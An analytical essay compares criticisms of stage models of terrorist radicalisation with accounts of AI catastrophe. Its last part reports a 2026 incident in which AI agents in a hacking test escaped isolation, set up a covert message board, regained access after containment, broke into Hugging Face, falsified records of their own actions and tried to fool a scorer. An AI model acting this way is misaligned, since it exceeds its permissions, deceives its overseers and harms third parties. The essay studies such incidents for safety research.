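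There is little direct evidence for the pyramids. One questionnaire study found that willingness to take legal action and willingness to take illegal, violent action were distinct and had different correlates. Another study compared the websites of 15 extremist groups. It found little difference between groups that kept to legal activism and groups that broke the law, but terrorist groups showed a stronger interest in power and less complex thinking. As McCauley and Moskalenko describe them, neither study followed individuals over time, so neither shows how often people skip a level or move down.

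McCauley and Moskalenko concede that some lone attackers also challenge their model, because strong feeling about a cause seems to lead these people directly to action. One example is Clayton Waagner, who used anthrax threats to shut down abortion clinics across the United States. He turned to action in a moment of strong emotion, while holding his stillborn granddaughter.

Both pyramids classify one person at a time, but other researchers looked for the cause of violence in conflicts between groups. Donatella della Porta compared underground groups of Italian and German leftists, Italian rightists, Basque nationalists and al-Qaeda jihadists. She found that violence spread when the police seemed to overreact to protest, and when rival factions tried to outdo each other. This is a positive feedback loop, in which attacks lead to crackdowns that bring the group new recruits. A staircase model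 follows only one person, so it leaves out this loop, which may explain why more people are radicalising.

### Testing the police model

Most of these objections rested on argument and selected examples. Klausen, a researcher at Brandeis University, was the first to test empirically whether the police model describes individuals. The project used this model because it was the most clearly laid out and therefore the easiest to test.

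Silber and Bhatt had not said which behaviours to expect, so Klausen listed 24 indicators and assigned nearly all of them to one of four stages: exploring extremist ideas, changing one's way of life, joining like-minded peers and training with them, and planning or committing a crime. After a pilot study, the team added some of the signs coders should look for and moved others. The results therefore apply to Klausen's version of the model, which the researchers had already adjusted to some of the evidence.

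The study covered 135 people who had become radicalised while living in the United States. Almost all had been convicted of terrorist offences or had died in the act. The team picked them at random from a pool of more than 300 and kept those with detailed enough records. Coders read court documents, online posts and press reports, and recorded the date each behaviour was first publicly observed. A computer program then marked any behaviour that appeared out of its predicted order in a person's timeline. For example, if someone changed their style of dress before starting to look for a radical preacher, the search for a preacher would count as out of order.

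Fourteen of the 24 indicators appeared in the predicted stage in at least three-quarters of the biographies that contained them. None of the 24 appeared in every biography.

| Behaviour | Predicted stage | Offenders who showed it (of 135) | Share of these in the predicted stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking information about jihadism | Exploring | 75 | 84% |
| Changing dress or habits for religious reasons | Changing way of life | 73 | 79.5% |
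| Spreading extremist material online | Changing way of life | 46 | 56.5% |
| Dropping out of school or college | Changing way of life | 43 | 49% |
| Immersion among extremist peers | Peers and training | 93 | 97% |
| Expressing a desire for action | Peers and training | 115 | 96.5% |
| Practical steps towards violence | Crime | 87 | 100% |

This is partial support for an order. Four of the 14 indicators that fit are crimes of the kind that put people in the sample, and each timeline ended with an arrest, a death or a departure to join a foreign group, so those four were almost bound to come last. Without them, 10 of the remaining 20 indicators fit.

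The model did worst in the stage of changing one's way of life, where only changes in dress and habits reached three-quarters. Only 21 of the 43 people who dropped out did so in the predicted stage. Another 6 dropped out before any sign of radicalisation, 11 while they were already immersed among peers or training, and 5 after they had begun to plan a crime.

No single behaviour was universal, which is evidence against treating any one indicator as a necessary step. It is weaker evidence against the stages themselves, because different behaviours can mark the same stage. Klausen found some sign of exploration in 125 of the 135 biographies. However, the team excluded people whose records gave no usable dates for two of the stages. This may have removed some of the clearest exceptions, because a person who skipped two stages could look the same as a person with a poor record.

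Klausen also looked for common sequences of three behaviours. The most frequent began with a sign of exploration, continued with immersion among peers and ended with an expressed desire for action. It appeared in 63 biographies, while the same sequence with the last two steps reversed appeared in 12. Even the most common sequence described fewer than half of the offenders.

That result agrees with Sageman's emphasis on friendship, but Klausen disagreed that people can become terrorists without first embracing the religious ideology. Only 8 of the 135 biographies contained no sign of religious commitment, and in all 8 the early records were poor. However, this check did not establish whether the signs in the other biographies came before the person became involved. Klausen accepted that religious commitment and violent extremism might develop together.

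Offenders may also date their beliefs too early in their own accounts. Douglas McCain, the first American to die fighting for the Islamic State, wrote in 2014 that he had converted to Islam ten years earlier. But he had continued to commit offences that Islam forbids, and became serious about the religion only around 2010. Klausen suspected that he had backdated his conversion to make his past fit his new beliefs.

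The method was even less suited to finding reversals, because coders recorded only the first appearance of each behaviour. The life stories still contain reversals. Elton Simpson was making early plans to join al-Shabaab, a Somali militant group, when the FBI caught him lying about them. He went back to low-level extremism for five years, then tried to attack an exhibition of cartoons of Muhammad in Texas in 2015. Najibullah Zazi travelled abroad to fight with the Taliban, but al-Qaeda sent him home to bomb the New York subway. He gave up the plan when he realised the authorities were watching him, and they arrested him days later.

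Klausen thought that what order there is came from the movement itself. Preachers and recruiters tell followers what to do next, such as finding companions or training with guns. If so, the order would change whenever recruiters changed their tactics, and might not hold for other extremists, such as violent white supremacists.

### What a sample of offenders cannot show

Everyone in Klausen's sample had gone on to commit a terrorist offence. Researchers call this selection on the outcome, which means choosing cases because the result of interest occurred. Such a sample can still refute the claim that a stage is necessary, because one well-documented exception is enough, and it can show the order in which offenders did things. But it cannot show how likely a person who enters a stage is to continue to violence, because it leaves out everyone who entered the stage and then stopped.

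Suppose 50,000 people in a country hold radical views and 100 of them turn to violence. Of these 100, 69 had immersed themselves among extremist peers, about the share Klausen found. The value of this behaviour as a warning sign depends on how many of the other 49,900 did the same.

| Share of the 49,900 non-violent people who show the sign | Total number of people who show the sign | Share of these who turn to violence |
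|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 119 | 58% |
| 1% | 568 | 12% |
| 10% | 5,059 | 1.4% |
| 69% | 34,500 | 0.2% |

A study of the 100 offenders would give the same result in every row. In the last row, the sign does not help predict violence, because 0.2 per cent of the people who show it are violent, the same share as among all 50,000. Klausen described the model as descriptive and urged caution about probabilities, but suggested that tracking behaviours in sequence might anticipate violence better than an unordered checklist. Klausen's study included no non-violent people, so it could not compare the two methods.

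Selection can distort timing as well. The median time from the first sign of interest to the offence was 64 months for people who began before 2010 and less than 19 months for those who began later. Klausen attributed the change to social media and to the Islamic State's willingness to accept almost anyone. Both may well have mattered, but part of the drop is a product of the study's design. Because the study dates from 2016, someone who began in 2011 could appear in it only by offending within about five years, while someone who began in 2001 had up to fifteen.

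Researchers can avoid the main problem by including people who did not turn to violence. McCauley and Moskalenko describe a rare example from 2010, in which Jamie Bartlett, Jonathan Birdwell and Michael King compared 58 terrorists with 28 non-violent Muslim radicals from the same five countries. Both groups had experienced some social exclusion, distrusted the government and hated Western foreign policy, and many people in both had gone through an identity crisis. Stage models place such experiences near the beginning of radicalisation, but here they led to different outcomes (multifinality). The non-violent radicals were more likely to have taken part in political protest, which suggests that protest was not simply an early step towards violence.

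Jensen and LaFree made a much larger comparison, using a database of 1,473 violent and non-violent extremists in the United States, including people on the far right and far left as well as Islamists. In their full statistical model, belonging to a clique, a small closed circle of extremist peers, multiplied the odds of violence (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) by about 2.5, with the other factors held constant. A criminal record from before radicalisation also raised the odds. Stable employment lowered them by about 43 per cent, but that effect disappeared among cases from after 2000.

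Klausen's finding that peers matter therefore holds up in a sample that includes non-violent people. But the comparison does not show whether cliques push their members towards violence or people who already want violence seek each other out.

### Eight combinations and fifteen exceptions

A statistical model of this kind estimates the average effect of each factor, so it can miss a factor that matters only in combination with others. To look for combinations, Jensen and LaFree compiled the life histories of 56 extremists who were radicalised in the United States between 1960 and 2013. They applied qualitative comparative analysis, which treats cases as members of sets and tests which conditions are necessary or sufficient for an outcome.

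In the example of the overflowing bath, the plug, the running tap and the sponge are together sufficient to ruin the ceiling. They are not necessary, because a burst pipe could also ruin it. The sponge cannot ruin the ceiling alone, but the plug and the tap would not ruin it without the sponge. Philosophers call the sponge an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a combination that is itself sufficient but not necessary.

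To find such combinations, researchers draw up a truth table with one row for every combination of conditions, which gives 2ᵏ rows for k conditions that can each be present or absent. They then check which combinations lead to the outcome and remove conditions that make no difference. For example, if the ceiling is ruined whether or not the downstairs neighbour is at home, they remove that condition from the explanation.

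Jensen and LaFree used a version with fuzzy sets, in which a case can belong to a set partly, with a score from 0 to 1. Let xᵢ be person i's score for a condition and yᵢ the same person's score for violent extremism. Two ratios then measure how consistently the evidence supports each claim:

necessity = Σ min(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σ yᵢ

sufficiency = Σ min(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σ xᵢ

Suppose three people score 1.0, 0.8 and 0.9 for living through a crisis in their community, and 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 for violent extremism. Each person's lower score is the one for violent extremism, so the lower scores and the violence scores both total 1.8. Dividing the total of the lower scores by the violence total gives 1 for necessity, and dividing it by the crisis total of 2.7 gives 0.67 for sufficiency. Researchers usually require at least 0.90 for necessity and 0.80 for sufficiency, so the crisis counts as necessary but not sufficient.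 It falls short on sufficiency because the third person lived through a crisis but was hardly violent.

Two conditions passed the test for necessity in the real data. One was a community crisis, in which people felt their community was a victim or under threat. The other was a radical change of outlook that aligned a person's worldview with an extremist movement's. These combined with other conditions in eight pathways, each sufficient for violent extremism. Most of the eight involved psychological or emotional vulnerability, for example after a trauma or a loss of personal significance.

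The finding about outlook is weaker than it sounds. The average outlook score across all 56 people, violent or not, was 0.96, and the average score for violent extremism was 0.68. With these averages, the ratio for necessity cannot fall below (0.68 − 0.04) / 0.68, or about 0.94, regardless of which people were violent. A condition that nearly everyone in a sample meets will always pass. Since the sample consisted of extremists, an extremist outlook may explain why they were in it without explaining why some became violent. The average for community crisis was lower, at 0.83, so that condition could have failed the test, which makes its passing more informative. If community crisis is a cause, it is a common cause, making several routes more likely at once.

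The eight pathways are direct evidence of equifinality, but they are not evidence against a fixed order within each pathway. As Jensen and LaFree used it, the method records which conditions were present together, not the order in which they arose. A defender of stage models could therefore accept all eight pathways and describe each as a separate sequence of stages.

The pathways also failed to account for 15 of the 35 violent cases, even though the analysis drew on more than 70 proposed causes from five schools of research and allowed them to combine freely. This proportion cannot be generalised to all violent extremists, because Jensen and LaFree deliberately included some people whom existing theories struggled to explain. Gaps in the public records may also have hidden some conditions.

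## Which of the criticisms apply to AI scenarios?

Researchers criticised stage models of radicalisation on five main grounds: beliefs often do not lead to action, evidence for the stages does not show that people move from one to the next, samples of offenders leave out everyone who stopped, different routes lead to violence, and the response to violence changes what happens next. Each criticism has a counterpart in accounts of AI catastrophe, but some apply much better than others. No published work appears to compare the two fields on all five points, so this comparison is original analysis.

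In the closest published work, *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment to test whether one AI system could push another towards more extreme beliefs. They did not examine stage models, and they warned that "AI agents are not models of humans".

### People who misuse AI, and AI systems themselves

The comparison is direct for people who might misuse AI, because some of them would be the same people that terrorism researchers study. In *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues (2021) say a central question is why most radicalised people never turn to violence. The same question applies to radicalised people who have an AI assistant, although the answer may change. *Dark Speculation* (2025) takes up the argument that few people both know how to make a biological weapon and want to use one. AI could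 give those who want to use one the skills they lack.

AI might also affect the desire. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, argues that long, emotionally responsive conversations with AI systems could speed up radicalisation without anyone intending it. It adds that the evidence from 2025 and 2026 does not prove a single causal pathway.

Radicalisation models apply to AI systems themselves only by analogy. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that AI models working inside government agencies pose a risk "functionally indistinguishable" from that of human insiders. Both have authorised access and can use it to do damage, intentionally or not. But they are alike in the harm they can do, whereas radicalisation models describe how a person comes to want to do harm. An employee and an AI model could leak the same document after developing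 in completely different ways.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, faced the same difficulty when they drafted a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) for an AI agent that writes code for a fictional robotics company. Part of the argument, which they took from Google DeepMind, treated an AI system's ability to act unnoticed as equivalent to a person's. They marked this as an unvalidated assumption.

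It is also unclear what the AI counterpart of the individual is. A radicalisation model follows one person, often for years. The counterpart could be an AI model, one running copy of it or a single conversation. The agents that Seckin and colleagues radicalised existed for only 30 turns of conversation.

### Capabilities and goals are not harm

The argument against merging belief with action becomes, for AI:

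1. Many accounts of catastrophe treat a dangerous capability or a misaligned goal (one that the developers did not intend) as a stage on the way to harm.
2. A system can have either without causing harm.
3. A system can cause harm without having either.
4. So neither is sufficient or necessary for harm, and a warning system that looks only for them will raise false alarms and miss some real dangers.

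The argument is valid, and the premise that a capability need not lead to harm is easy to accept, since the same skills are used in legitimate work. The evidence about goals is indirect because researchers usually have to infer a model's goals from what it writes. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) described situations to models and asked which of ten values, such as security and achievement, their advice should encourage. The models then wrote the advice, and other language models judged which values it expressed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4o scored 0.45 on a sample of 500 situations, compared with 0.30 for random answers. When it reasoned step by step before answering, its score fell to 0.42. Two of the other three models also did worse after reasoning, and one did slightly better.

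Written advice is a mild form of action, so we can learn little from this result about whether a model with a dangerous goal would pursue it. The result does show that a model's stated values are a poor guide even to what it writes next. The gap between belief and action mainly led police to spend time on people who would never attack anyone. False reassurance may be a greater problem for AI developers, because a model can endorse a value in a test and neglect it in use.

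The experiment by Seckin and colleagues has the same limitation. They based 3,309 personas on people who had answered a large American survey, and had a small language model play each one. A second copy tried to make one of the persona's beliefs more extreme, even if the belief was as harmless as "Retirement enhances quality of life". Every five turns, the researchers asked the persona how much money and time it would give to the belief, and whether it would go to war for it. The answers became more extreme than in neutral conversations, especially when the belief had mattered to the persona from the start. But no agent spent money or attacked anyone, so in McCauley and Moskalenko's terms the experiment measured opinion. Rewording the question about war also changed the results.

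The claim that an AI system could cause harm without a misaligned goal needs less argument. Pistillo and colleagues point out that definitions of insider risk include carelessness and mistakes. Barrett and colleagues set their fictional company a target of less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that its coding agent would cause unacceptable harm over three months. They allotted half of this probability to human malice and a quarter each to mistakes and scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues a goal that the company did not intend. These figures are targets rather than estimates, but a model of scheming alone would still cover only a quarter of the risk the company was prepared to accept.

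Another claim in the DeepMind argument was that harm from scheming requires both skill at acting unnoticed and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of how and where the system is being used. Barrett and colleagues objected that a misaligned AI system without situational awareness could still do harm. It may act even if it doesn't know whether anyone is watching.

Counterterrorism officials looked mainly for motivation, however, whereas AI companies mostly measure capability. Guidance from Britain's National Protective Security Authority, which Barrett and colleagues compared with their safety case, regards both, along with opportunity, as necessary for malicious behaviour. Capability may be the more useful sign if McCauley and Moskalenko are right about means and opportunity. But every copy of a capable model has the same skills, including the copies doing harmless work. Measuring capability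 can therefore show which models need safeguards, but not which copy or user will cause harm.

For human attackers, the importance of this criticism depends on why most radicals do not act. Suppose that 500 of 50,000 radicals turn to violence, and another 500 would do so if they knew how. An AI system that taught them would double the number of attackers, but 98 per cent of radicals would still never act, so the criticism of stage models would remain sound. If instead the radicals who do not act have no wish to attack anyone, better instructions will make little difference.

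People already willing to attack others can adopt a new method quickly. Kempkey and colleagues report that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022. They attribute the spread so far to human skill, not AI, and expect practical barriers to keep limiting how much harm AI-assisted attackers can do.

### Evidence for stages and evidence for transitions

Lygre's objection to the staircase model applies to AI almost unchanged. Pistillo and colleagues list behaviours that researchers have observed in AI models, including lying, sabotage, blackmail and attempts to copy themselves elsewhere. Even if we knew how often each behaviour occurs, we would not know how often one leads to another, so we can't assume that they form a route in which a system lies to its overseers, escapes and then does damage.

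Suppose a model lies in 30 per cent of tests and tries to copy itself in 30 per cent. If A is lying and B is copying, the probability that both occur in the same test can lie anywhere in this range:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

With these figures, P(A and B) could be anything from 0 to 30 per cent. The probability that a model which lies will also try to copy itself is P(A and B) divided by P(A), so it could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. More tests of each behaviour on its own would not narrow either range. Even a test in which both occur would not show that one caused the other.

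Carlsmith acknowledged the problem in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He described experiments that look for the components of scheming one at a time, or create them artificially, hoping to learn whether they might arise together. The plan was to make the experiments gradually more realistic, with less deliberate prompting of the behaviour. Pistillo and colleagues likewise caution that a model that misbehaves in controlled tests will not necessarily misbehave in use.

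AI researchers are better placed than terrorism researchers to fill this gap, because they can start several runs from the same point. Seckin and colleagues waited until a persona had named one belief that mattered to it and one that did not, then ran separate conversations about each, some neutral and some meant to radicalise. They also left their questions out of the conversation history so that answering could not influence what the persona did next, whereas a human participant would remember the questions. Researchers could test a transition similarly, by comparing runs in which a model has just lied with otherwise identical runs in which it has not.

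This works only for transitions that can be reproduced in a laboratory. No one can safely test how often an escaped AI system gains lasting control of a country, and accounts of takeover depend heavily on such steps.

Stages can still be useful as categories. ISD's *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026) compares chatbots' responses across phases of radicalisation. Such a comparison can reveal weaknesses in a chatbot even if real people do not pass through the phases in order.

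### No catastrophes to study

Radicalisation researchers sampled too many offenders and too few people who had stopped. The protocol for a review by Wolfowicz and colleagues therefore requires studies to include people who do not show the outcome. An AI catastrophe has never happened, so the criticism in its original form cannot apply to catastrophes. But the lack of cases creates a more basic problem, because there can be no exceptions to refute the claim that a stage is necessary.

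Authors must then take their stages from somewhere else. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) sets out routes by which a superintelligent AI could seize control, and takes its structure from the published literature. This makes the literature's assumptions easier to inspect, but a stage could appear in the model because many authors had repeated it. That is also a form of selection, and it favours scenarios that writers found plausible or easy to tell.

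The absence of catastrophes is weak evidence that the risk is low. Kempkey and colleagues make this point about the Cold War, when no small conflict grew into a war between the great powers. They attribute this to governments managing a continuously high risk, sometimes only barely. If the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe were 26 per cent, the chance of ten years without one would be 0.74¹⁰, or about 5 per cent. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be evidence against a constant yearly risk above 26 per cent, but would do little to rule out 10 or 20 per cent. They would be even weaker evidence if AI systems were becoming more capable each year.

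Waiting for better evidence may be dangerous. No one would be left to study an extinction, and *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) argues that even indirect evidence usually requires someone to build powerful AI, which raises the risk if the risk is real.

Selection on the outcome is again the ordinary problem for studies of lesser harms and of people who misuse AI. If most convicted attackers had asked a chatbot about explosives, the company behind it would still need to know how many students, novelists and miners had done the same. *The Base Rate Study* addresses this problem for violent extremism by estimating how common various risk indicators are. The problem is easier to solve in tests of AI systems, because researchers can record every run and report the uneventful ones too.

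### Several routes to the same harm

The criticism that a model of one route is incomplete applies to human attackers without modification. McCauley and Moskalenko distinguish five trajectories into terrorism, including acting alone, joining a group that is already violent, and turning violent as part of a small, isolated group. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that employees of AI companies might steal or misuse a model because of a personal grievance, an ideology or loyalty to a foreign state. A company that looks only for aggrieved employees could easily miss a spy who has no grievance.

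For AI systems, the routes are so far mostly hypothetical. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental tasks, poses several independent catastrophic risks. Even if every such system did what its developers intended, people could still use one to cause a catastrophe, or smaller harms could add up to a catastrophe. Sotala, in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, also describes several ways an AI takeover could happen. He varies five factors: how great an advantage the AI has, when it turns against people, how it becomes dangerous, how it gains autonomy and how many AIs are involved. Two options for each factor would give 32 combinations, although some might be impossible.

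Jensen and LaFree found their eight pathways in the lives of real people, whereas an author can invent further routes to an AI catastrophe without showing that any of them is feasible. Imagining several routes is enough to refute a claim that only one is possible, but it doesn't show that a model of one route leaves out much of the risk.

Several routes can also share a necessary step. EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives the example of a disaster D that happens if conditions C₁ and C₂ are both true, or if C₃ is true:

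D = (C₁ and C₂) or C₃

Preventing C₁ alone does not prevent the disaster, because C₃ is enough to cause it. But suppose each route also requires a condition S:

D = S and ((C₁ and C₂) or C₃)

Preventing S now blocks both routes. In Kempkey and colleagues' analysis of smaller conflicts, every pathway depends on the groups involved gaining access to sufficiently capable AI. If so, controlling access could work even though the routes differ, but only until anyone could download an equally capable model. Radicalisation has no shared condition that is as easy to control. One that Jensen and LaFree found is a crisis in a community, which governments can't simply end.

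### Responses that change the route

A fixed sequence leaves out how people respond once they notice something is wrong. Terrorism researchers learned that a response can make matters worse. After the attacks in Paris in November 2015, French police searched homes without warrants and put suspects under house arrest. McCauley and Moskalenko argue that this helped the Islamic State, which hoped to convince European Muslims that their future was with the group. They call the tactic of provoking an overreaction "jujitsu politics", because the attacker uses the opponent's strength against them.

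AI systems do not have a population of sympathisers who become angry when the police arrive, so this mechanism does not apply to them, but the broader argument does. If states, companies or the public respond to early signs of danger in ways that change the chance of later stages, any estimate for the whole sequence assumes a particular response. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one expert thought a catastrophe "quite likely" under business as usual but avoidable with practical safeguards. The expert attributed much of the improvement to slower AI progress and to rules that would force companies to adopt basic internal security.

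A response can also increase the danger without any opponent planning it. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a country that races to build AGI gives safety a lower priority, so its attempt to gain security raises the risk of catastrophe. The Center on Long-Term Risk found that different kinds of AI misuse can require responses that seem to conflict. For example, restricting a powerful system to a few organisations may keep it away from terrorists but give those organisations more power over everyone else.

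An AI system may adapt to safeguards. Barrett and colleagues designed their safeguards for a coding agent that has read the company's entire review process and can spread harmful code over many separate changes, each of which might look innocent to a reviewer. They also considered that a model might perform well in tests to keep its place in the company. This resembles how terrorists change their methods after a plot fails, except that the AI system might adapt in advance.

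This criticism matters more if people lose control of AI gradually than if AI takes over within days. During a gradual loss of control, governments and companies could respond many times, so a fixed sequence of events that omits their responses would soon be wrong. In a takeover within days, they might have no chance to respond, so omitting their responses would make little difference. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance will therefore also disagree about how much this criticism matters.

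### Where the analogy with AI systems breaks down

People radicalise separately, even when they influence one another, but copies of an AI model share the same training. Suppose 100 people each have an independent 1 per cent chance of becoming violent. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent, while it is practically impossible that all 100 will. Now suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a model has a hidden fault that would make all 100 of its copies do harm. The average number of harmful cases is one in both examples, but with the AI model there is a 99 per cent chance that no copy does harm and a 1 per cent chance that all of them do. A long record without trouble is therefore less reassuring for the AI copies than for the people.

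AI systems are also more reversible than people, since developers can suspend, retrain or withdraw a model and no government can do that to a person's mind. In the safety case by Barrett and colleagues, the company responds to confirmed scheming by suspending the agent and removing the code it has written since the last verified version. But some of that code may already be in robots that customers have bought, and a developer cannot withdraw a stolen copy of a model.

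Klausen suspected that recruiters were responsible for much of the order in radicalisation. Developers have far more influence over an AI system than recruiters have over recruits, because they choose its training data, its tools and when it gets access to them. The order of stages could therefore be quite regular for one generation of models and different for the next. Barrett and colleagues limit their claim about code review to a specific version of the agent, with specific permissions and surrounding software. If any of these change, the agent may only propose code until the company repeats its checks.

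Technical prerequisites must still be met in a strict order, but meeting one does not make the next step likely. If A is access to a computer powerful enough to run an AI system and B is an escaped system running on that computer, then P(A | B) = 1, but P(B | A) could be tiny, since most suitable computers will presumably never run an escaped system.

Finally, terrorism researchers could revise their models after each attack. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes the conventional view of an AI catastrophe as an abrupt event that kills everyone or damages civilisation beyond recovery. If the first such event is also the last, no one can use it to correct the model. The lack of a chance to correct the model is a reason to act on weaker evidence than would justify action against a person, especially when the action is to delay or withdraw a product, but it doesn't make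 the stages any more realistic.

### How well each criticism carries over

| Criticism of radicalisation models | AI counterpart | People who misuse AI | AI systems themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief is not action | A dangerous capability or misaligned goal is not yet harm, and harm can come without either | Directly, although AI may give willing people the means they lacked | Well in principle, but the proportion of radicals who act does not carry over, because copies can fail together |
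| Evidence for stages does not support the transitions | Tests of separate behaviours do not show that one leads to another | Directly | Very well, although researchers can test some transitions by repeating runs from the same point |
| Samples contain only people who became violent | There are no catastrophes to study, so stages come from published scenarios | Directly for actual attacks, but not for an AI-assisted catastrophe, which has no cases | Only in altered form, because the problem is missing cases, not a biased sample of them |
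| Many routes lead to violence | Misaligned AI, misuse and accumulating harms could each end in catastrophe | Directly | Well, but the routes are mostly hypothetical and may share a step that people can block |
| Responses change the route | Regulation, racing and new safeguards change the chance of later stages | Directly, including the danger of a backlash | Well for gradual routes and poorly for very fast ones, with no clear counterpart to sympathisers' anger |

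## Do AI incidents and tests so far show a staged order?

No AI system has caused a catastrophe, but investigators have reconstructed some smaller incidents in enough detail to check the order of events. The best documented happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) and they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

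Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published a technical report with a dated list of events. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focuses on the week of the attack. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

### From a missing file to a break-in

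The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it in an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

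The behaviour behind the attack had begun two months earlier, during training. The dates below come from OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training, stuck on a task that requires the internet, tries to get online and fails |
| 12–13 May | An agent uses a shared service for installing software to leave a note asking for a missing file. Other agents find such notes and add their own, creating an unofficial message board |
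| 26 May | Agents use the service to get online. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices some of the activity |
| 26 June | Agents taking ExploitGym gain administrator control of the service |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity crashes the service. OpenAI takes it offline, revokes the agents' access and rebuilds it |
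| 7–8 July | Testing resumes. Agents get online again and set up a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and shares them |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | An alert about other activity leads OpenAI to discover its part in the break-in |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the earlier events as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

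OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for the July tests and intended each to work alone. According to METR, about 1,200 of them used the new message board, where they sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

Part of the incident resembles a kill chain, because some steps could only happen in order. The agents had to get online before they could reach Hugging Face, and each level of access to its systems helped them gain the next. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator control over several groups of machines.

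Two earlier steps switched order between May and July. In May, agents exchanged notes two weeks before they used the shared service to get online, and the notes helped. In July, agents got online about 16 hours before they had a working message board, so they did not need one to do it.

In parallel, some agents also attacked OpenAI's own research systems from 9 July. OpenAI concluded that these attacks contributed nothing to the break-in at Hugging Face, but they set off the alert that started the investigation. OpenAI warned other organisations not to assume that sophisticated cyber operations "proceed linearly".

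### An attack the agents did not need

METR inferred that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to produce the expected answer to any task. But their written reasoning showed that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each answer, and they hoped that data held by Hugging Face would help them fool this check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's version of the test included no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

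So the break-in was unnecessary even for the agents' own goal. Someone listing the steps required for that goal in advance would have left it out, because it resulted from the agents' mistake about the test.

OpenAI instead described the agents as looking for solutions to steal. METR's explanation fits better with the fact that many agents were already confident their tasks had no proper solution. However, METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts to study and only six days at OpenAI's offices, so it relied heavily on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the agents reading the transcripts had misled it.

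Both motives are much more modest than those in most stories of AI takeover. Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task.

Concealment and attack overlapped in the Hugging Face incident, whereas in Bostrom's account an AI prepares in secret and only then acts openly. At least 20 per cent of the agents in METR's data showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all of them small tests. In every case METR saw, the agents reasoned about fooling the scorer, not people. Neither the account of the Hugging Face incident nor METR's describes an intelligence explosion beforehand.

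### Who joined and who did not

Impossible tasks seem to have drawn many agents to the message board. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks were 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

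Agents with solvable tasks sometimes used the board too, so an impossible task was not necessary. Agents were more likely to take part when OpenAI allowed them to reason for longer.

METR could not make a similar comparison between agents, because OpenAI had selected the transcripts for signs that the agent had used the board or taken part in the intrusion. The sample was therefore selected on the outcome, as in Klausen's study of offenders. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, about 94 per cent never used the board. The transcripts cannot show how many of those had an impossible task and gave up.

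METR counted 533 agents that were active during the attack and had found the board at least four hours before it began. Over 90 per cent of them quickly joined the attack. Agents that arrived during the attack also joined very quickly. They found credentials and techniques ready to use, so they could skip work that others had spent days on.

### A safer state that did not last

OpenAI returned its systems to a safer state by taking the shared service offline on 5 July. The agents were online again less than three days later.

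The repair had changed the service but not the research model, which OpenAI had trained while the first message board and the internet access existed. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating or probing systems outside their task. This created a positive feedback loop, in which agents that got round an obstacle scored well and training then made that behaviour more likely. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

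The attack on Hugging Face subsided before OpenAI knew about it. Many agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that the earlier agents had left in the shared service and used it to regain administrator control, so they could start further along the route than the first agents had.

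OpenAI then contained the agents in several steps. On 20 July it blocked the test and disabled the parts of the service that agents had used as a message board. It reported shutting down the research model and closely related models by 23 July, but found one more version still running and shut it down on 29 July. By then the agents had copied four of Hugging Face's private code repositories, and the shutdowns could not undo that.

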